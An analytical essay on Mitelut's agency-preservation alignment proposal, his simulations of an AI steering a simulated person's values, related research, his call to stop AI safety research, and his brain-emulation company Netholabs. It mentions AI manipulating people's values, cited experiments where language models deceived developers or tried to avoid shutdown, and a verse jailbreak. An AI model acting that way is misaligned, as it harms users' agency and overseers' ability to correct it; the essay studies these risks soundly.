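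It is harder to say where the values come from. Someone must decide which goals serve a person's well-being, and people disagree even about their own. A strict penalty could also paralyse the AI, because most worthwhile choices close off others. Someone who trains as a surgeon, for example, gives up most chances of becoming a concert pianist. The preprint makes this problem worse by extending the penalty to everyone an action affects, since one person's new option often limits another person's options.

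A reader of the forum summary questioned the need for a separate score. The reader argued that wanting to keep one's options is a typical human value, so an AI that learned human values would learn this one too. Mitelut replied that agency needs priority, probably outside the standard optimisation, because otherwise the system will put pressure on truth and other values. Mitelut added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. This is a good reason not to let an AI trade agency freely against convenience, but it doesn't show that agency is a different kind of problem from other values, and honesty or privacy might deserve the same protection.

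Once AI systems are much more intelligent than people, Mitelut also wants them, rather than people, to judge whether an action preserves agency. This follows from the claim that people can't detect manipulation. But then people must trust the AI's judgement without being able to check it. Developers would still need to get the AI to care about the right thing, which is the alignment problem. Handing over the decision also takes away some of the control the proposal is meant to protect.

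### The simulations

The preprint tests the idea with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. The person learns by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an action's expected value whenever the reward differs from it. The actions give rewards with different probabilities but are equally good in the long run. The actions' values also drift at random, to represent gradual changes in what people care about.

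An AI then works out the best action, suggests it and slightly raises its value. In one version, each increase is 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations. Within an episode of 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose a single action almost all the time. Averaged over 100 episodes, nearly all the reward comes from one action, and the total is much higher than without the AI.

Such a weak push can matter because random changes partly cancel out, while pushes in one direction add up. If the random steps are independent, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100 times the size of one step ($\sqrt{10{,}000}$). If the AI makes the same number of pushes, all on one action and each 1/200 the size of a random step, they move that action's value by 50 times the size of a step ($10{,}000/200$), or half the typical random drift. The person's learning adds to the effect by favouring whichever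 action has recently brought the highest reward.

In other runs the AI never updated its initial knowledge of the person's values, a safeguard that other researchers had proposed for recommendation systems that spread polarising content. The results were similar. These runs don't answer the point about scoring an AI against people's original intent, because the programmers again made the AI push up the value of its suggestion. The simulation shows what happens if an AI does this, but not that an intent-aligned AI would choose to.

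The simulated person also earns more reward with the AI than without it. Whether this person is worse off depends on whether options have value beyond the rewards they bring. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew think they do, because circumstances change and people may later need the options they lost. The simulated person never needs the lost options later, so the simulation can't measure this harm.

### A proposed field of "agency foundations"

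The preprint proposes a new research field called agency foundations. Mitelut starts by asking how an AI with good intentions and perfect knowledge of human values should treat people. Researchers could study this with games in which one player is nearly all-powerful and completely truthful. They could also look inside AI systems to see how the systems represent the agency of others, and try to write human rights, such as freedom from enslavement, as formal rules.

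In related earlier work from 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained "altruistic" agents to help another agent without knowing its goal, by increasing the number of situations it could reach. But having ten more brands of toothpaste to choose from is worth less than having one more possible career, so an AI would need to know which options matter. That requires some of the knowledge of human values that the method was meant to do without.

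Another proposal is to study how well AI can learn to predict people's behaviour from data on their internal states, including brain recordings. Mitelut wants to know the limits of such predictions before companies build products on them. The research would also help to develop the prediction technology, and Mitelut's summary doesn't discuss this trade-off.

### The 2024 paper and later research

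The ICML paper appeared as a position paper, a category for arguments about what the field should do. It lists Mitelut's affiliation as Forum Basiliense at the University of Basel. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew added to their earlier claim that AI aligned only to human intent would be insufficient even if it were truthful. The abstract is more cautious than the preprint's. In 2023 they wrote that agency "needs to be separated explicitly and a priori", and in 2024 that it "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for". The later abstract also leaves out the simulations and the idea that AI systems should take over the evaluation. But the new title says that intent-aligned AI "must" optimise for agency preservation, and the introduction keeps the claim that such systems converge on removing human control.

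Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyze changing preferences more carefully in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper from the same conference. They model people whose preferences an AI can influence, and show that treating those preferences as fixed can reward the AI for changing them in ways people don't want. This supports Mitelut's main worry. They then compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for change, and find that each one either permits some unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The same trade-off arises in setting the size of the penalty in agency preservation.

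Ghaznavi and Marioriyad (2025), in *AI and Human Agency*, used the position paper's diagrams for a discussion session at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They presented the paper's argument alongside experiments in which language models deceived their developers or tried to avoid being shut down. Those experiments are about AI that works against people's intentions, so they provide little evidence about whether AI that follows those intentions is dangerous.

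People could lose control without any manipulation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, people lose that leverage, even if what they want never changes. This is a more convincing explanation than manipulation for the large-scale loss of power Mitelut describes, because it relies on ordinary competition between institutions. Protecting each person's goals from an AI's influence would not be enough to prevent this loss.

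Software development is a smaller example. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Alex Tamkin points out that programmers used to read each suggestion from an AI before accepting it. When many AI agents change the same code, people struggle to follow the changes, even if no agent is misaligned or more capable than a human expert. Researchers can measure this kind of loss, for example by testing whether programmers can still explain and correct their own code.

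The most direct test so far is *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues. They checked whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values, among other things. Support for agency was low to moderate and did not consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. These results fit the view that preserving agency must be a separate goal. But the benchmark scores single conversations, while Mitelut's prediction is about people's options after years of relying on AI.

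## The call to stop AI safety research, and Netholabs

In May 2024, a year after the preprint with Smith and Vamplew, Mitelut argued in a short LessWrong post, *The case for stopping AI safety research*, that AI safety research was making AI more dangerous. Mitelut thought that safety researchers were still solving easy problems, and that AI companies got the results for free, which helped them build more capable systems sooner.

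Mitelut also worried about fixing the easy problems, expecting that the only failures left would be too subtle for people to understand or predict. AI systems were still failing in obvious ways that people could manage. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon when asked in verse embarrasses its developer in public.

Mitelut also expected in the post that huge sets of biometric data and brain recordings from people would enter AI training within five to seven years. This would probably bring breakthroughs in long-term planning and social understanding, and raise existential risk "radically". Mitelut thought that stopping safety research, or moving it inside companies under security guarantees, would slow progress somewhat and might let the public see more of the harm while it was still manageable.

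Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one good example of what Mitelut had in mind. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and OpenAI then used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

### The replies

Several readers thought the title was too broad. One said the argument applied to well-funded work on current systems, such as testing them or studying their inner workings, but not to smaller research programmes. Mitelut replied that a one-minute post can't cover every nuance and that the aim was to start a discussion, because there had been almost none. Another reader pointed out that a paper Mitelut had linked proposed what looked like normal safety research. It would therefore be hard to exempt Mitelut's own proposals from a general stop.

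One commenter assumed that more than ten times as many people work on making AI capable as on making it safe, and that both groups are equally good at research. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, it would advance less than 10% faster. But if safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their speed, the world would lose half its progress on safety. This is a strong argument against stopping all safety research. Its weak point is the assumption that safety researchers can't contribute to capabilities out of proportion to their numbers. A single technique, such as human feedback, can matter far more than the average paper, which is a reason to withhold particular results rather than end the research.

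Other readers doubted that stopping would slow AI much. One argued that progress comes from scale, and that safety research produces neither better hardware nor more efficient algorithms. Another thought that developers with unreliable models might try to get more value from them by making them more capable. A third asked what Mitelut would do with the extra time, since a year's delay does not by itself lead to a better outcome.

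Mitelut also got some support. One reader who didn't want to end safety research still found it odd that nobody seemed to have a specific account of how tuning and studying language models would lead to safe artificial general intelligence. Others said researchers should at least consider keeping some results secret.

In February 2025 Mitelut repeated the argument in a LessWrong comment, writing that "AI safety is AI dev" and had been for years. Mitelut added that stopping it all would lengthen timelines, meaning the time left before very powerful AI arrives.

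### What brain emulation requires

While making this argument, Mitelut was working on whole-brain emulation, a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as it does. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a digital model based on both, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The map, called a connectome, shows which neurons are connected but not what they do from moment to moment, and recordings of their activity often don't show which other neurons caused it.

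Nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best prospects are animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Whole-brain recording is already feasible in these animals, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025). The same post warns of a widening gap across the field between researchers' ability to map ever larger connectomes and their much weaker ability to record activity across them.

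A mouse has about 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that mapping them all would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then have to check the software's tracing of each neuron, which would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Prices are falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the total cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects that it will approach $1 by 2030. At $14 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost about $1 billion.

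So far, researchers have mapped both the wiring and the activity of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which took seven years. That sample contains half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and about 4 kilometres of nerve fibre, according to the Allen Institute's *The digital brain*. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times larger.

Simulations are already much bigger than that. In November 2025 Dueweke (2025) described a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the simulation can't reproduce any particular mouse's wiring. It is useful for studying how a disease might spread through a brain, but it is not an emulation in the sense used here. The main obstacle to emulation is a lack of good data, more than hardware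 or algorithms.

### Mitelut's "lo-fi" approach

Mitelut hopes to emulate brains without the wiring map. "Lo-fi", or low-fidelity, emulation trains a model on partial recordings of an animal's brain and behaviour until the model acts like the animal, without copying every neuron. *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* presents this as a possibly quicker route to mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, than recording every neuron.

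Mitelut explained the idea at a Foresight Institute workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, the same month as the post about safety research. Rao (2024) summarises the talk in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*. Mitelut planned to make long electrical recordings from rodents moving freely in an open space and to train a model on them. The model would learn to predict the animal's next brain state and movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

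A preprint from the same month gives the details. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, divides the brain into parcels, which can be as large as a brain area or as small as a neuron. Let $w_t$ stand for the activity of all the parcels at time $t$, $s_t$ for what the animal senses and $b_t$ for its behaviour. In simplified form, the emulator consists of two functions learned from data:

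$$w_t = R(w_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = E(w_t)$$

The first predicts brain activity from activity a moment earlier, and the second predicts behaviour from brain activity. Neither has to match a real mechanism in the brain. The method works with parcels of any size, but Mitelut expects predictions to improve as the parcels get smaller and the recordings longer. This is what "scale-dependent" means. Researchers would start with coarse recordings, measure the emulator's accuracy, and move to finer recordings as the technology allows.

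Mitelut argues that enough data is within reach. If each parcel's activity in each millisecond counts as one token, the unit of text used to train language models, recording 32 parcels in one rodent for 30 days gives about 80 billion tokens. Recording 128 parcels in each of 15 rodents for two years gives about 120 trillion, similar to Mitelut's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI.

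The comparison makes the brain data seem more informative than it is. Electrical activity in a brain area changes little from one millisecond to the next, so most of these tokens repeat the one before, while each word of a text usually adds something new. In a mouse, the 128 parcels would also each cover about half a million neurons. The mouse study points to the same difficulty, since film of the whole visible cortex gave only weak predictions of a lever pull several seconds ahead. An emulator would need to predict every kind of behaviour much better than this, although it could update its predictions at each moment.

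In the preprint, Mitelut also argues that a sufficiently precise emulator would probably be conscious. Surgeons can produce emotions, images or an urge to act by electrically stimulating the brain of an awake patient. Mitelut concludes that a conscious state depends only on which neural states occur and in what order, not on what caused them. It would then make no difference whether the eyes, an electrode or a computer model drove the neurons.

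The stimulation experiments don't support that last step. They show that an outside cause can produce an experience in a living brain, but an emulator only calculates what neurons would do. The argument is even weaker for lo-fi emulators, which don't reproduce the states of individual neurons.

Mitelut proposed a version of the Turing test to decide when an emulator is good enough. In the original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Mitelut's version would compare an animal's natural behaviour with that of its model. To show that the model copies a particular animal, the test would have to distinguish that animal from others of its species, since a model of an average mouse might also look convincing. Foresight gave Mitelut an AI safety grant for this work, which built on several weeks of rodent recordings at NYU.

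Mitelut joined the workshop's group on lo-fi emulation, which estimated that a mouse study would cost $5–10 million and that a comprehensive human model could take 20 years. Elsewhere, Rao gives figures of at least $20 million and four years for a mouse, and $1–2 billion and seven years for a human. Rao calls the workshop's estimates speculative, and the gap between 7 and 20 years supports that description.

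### Netholabs

Mitelut's company, Netholabs, is meant to collect the data this approach needs. The directory of Protocol Labs, a technology network, lists it as a British startup in "longitudinal neuroethology", the study of brain activity during natural behaviour over long periods. The company is developing naturalistic enclosures, automating the recording of brains and behaviour, and building AI models to analyse the results.

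Netholabs was probably founded between May 2024, when Mitelut's preprint listed only the University of Basel and the Foresight Institute as affiliations, and July 2025, when PL Network listed Mitelut as the company's founder and chief executive. According to that listing, an early goal was to create the first "digital twins" of rodents. Christian Aleksander Larsen, who also works at Netholabs and has a background in fundraising and technology, writes that the company is trying to create the world's largest curated sets of combined brain and behaviour data.

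In its directory entry, still online on 30 July 2026, Netholabs gives its ultimate goal as "developing scaling laws for whole-brain-emulation and mind uploading in humans". A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as its size or training data grows. For emulation, it could show how much more accurate emulators become when researchers record more neurons or record for longer. If the errors stopped shrinking while the emulator was still inaccurate, more data of the same kind wouldn't help, and researchers would need finer recordings. Measuring this would directly test Mitelut's lo-fi approach. But a law found in rodents might not hold for people, and few people would agree to have electrodes in their brains for two years.

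On 26 August 2026, the company's website instead described Netholabs as a "neolab", or new AI research company, "building general intelligence at biological efficiency". Netholabs wants to use recordings from living animals to train the world's largest neural foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. In the near term, it expects these to lead to more efficient AI, more capable robots and "personalized intelligence". The site doesn't mention emulation or uploading, though that plan needs the same recordings. The directory entry is undated and may be much older, so the difference could reflect a change of direction or just a different audience.

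The website lists seven partners and affiliations but not what each one provides:

- PL Neuro
- NVIDIA's Inception programme for startups
- the Foresight Institute
- the University of Sussex
- Imperial College London
- the Swiss National Science Foundation
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some of these organisations give grants, but being on the list doesn't show that they funded Netholabs. Foresight's AI safety grant, for example, went to Mitelut for the behaviour models. The site gives no funding amounts, data sets or results, so it is too early to judge how well the company's approach works.

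It is also slightly unclear where Mitelut works now. On 9 September 2026 his Foresight Institute profile still listed the posts at NYU and Basel, but it is probably out of date, since the dated talks on it are all from 2024. The post at Netholabs is more likely to be current, although the company's website doesn't name its staff.

### The warning and the company

The company's aims are hard to reconcile with Mitelut's post of May 2024. Mitelut objected to safety research because it sped up AI development, but Netholabs wants to make AI more capable and efficient directly. It also plans to train AI on brain recordings, which is close to the development that Mitelut expected to raise existential risk. The warning was about human data, and the company's known plans start with rodents, but its directory entry lists human mind uploading as part of the ultimate goal.

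Some people see brain emulation as a form of safety work. Foresight funds it partly because it expects emulations to be easier to align with human values than AI systems that have less in common with the human brain. This reasoning applies to copies of human brains, since a copy of a rodent's brain would have a rodent's motives. Participants in the 2024 workshop also saw dangers, warning that people or AI systems could abuse large collections of brain and behaviour data, and that research on brain-like AI could speed up the development of unaligned AI.

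Mitelut does not appear to have explained publicly how the company's work fits with the 2024 post.
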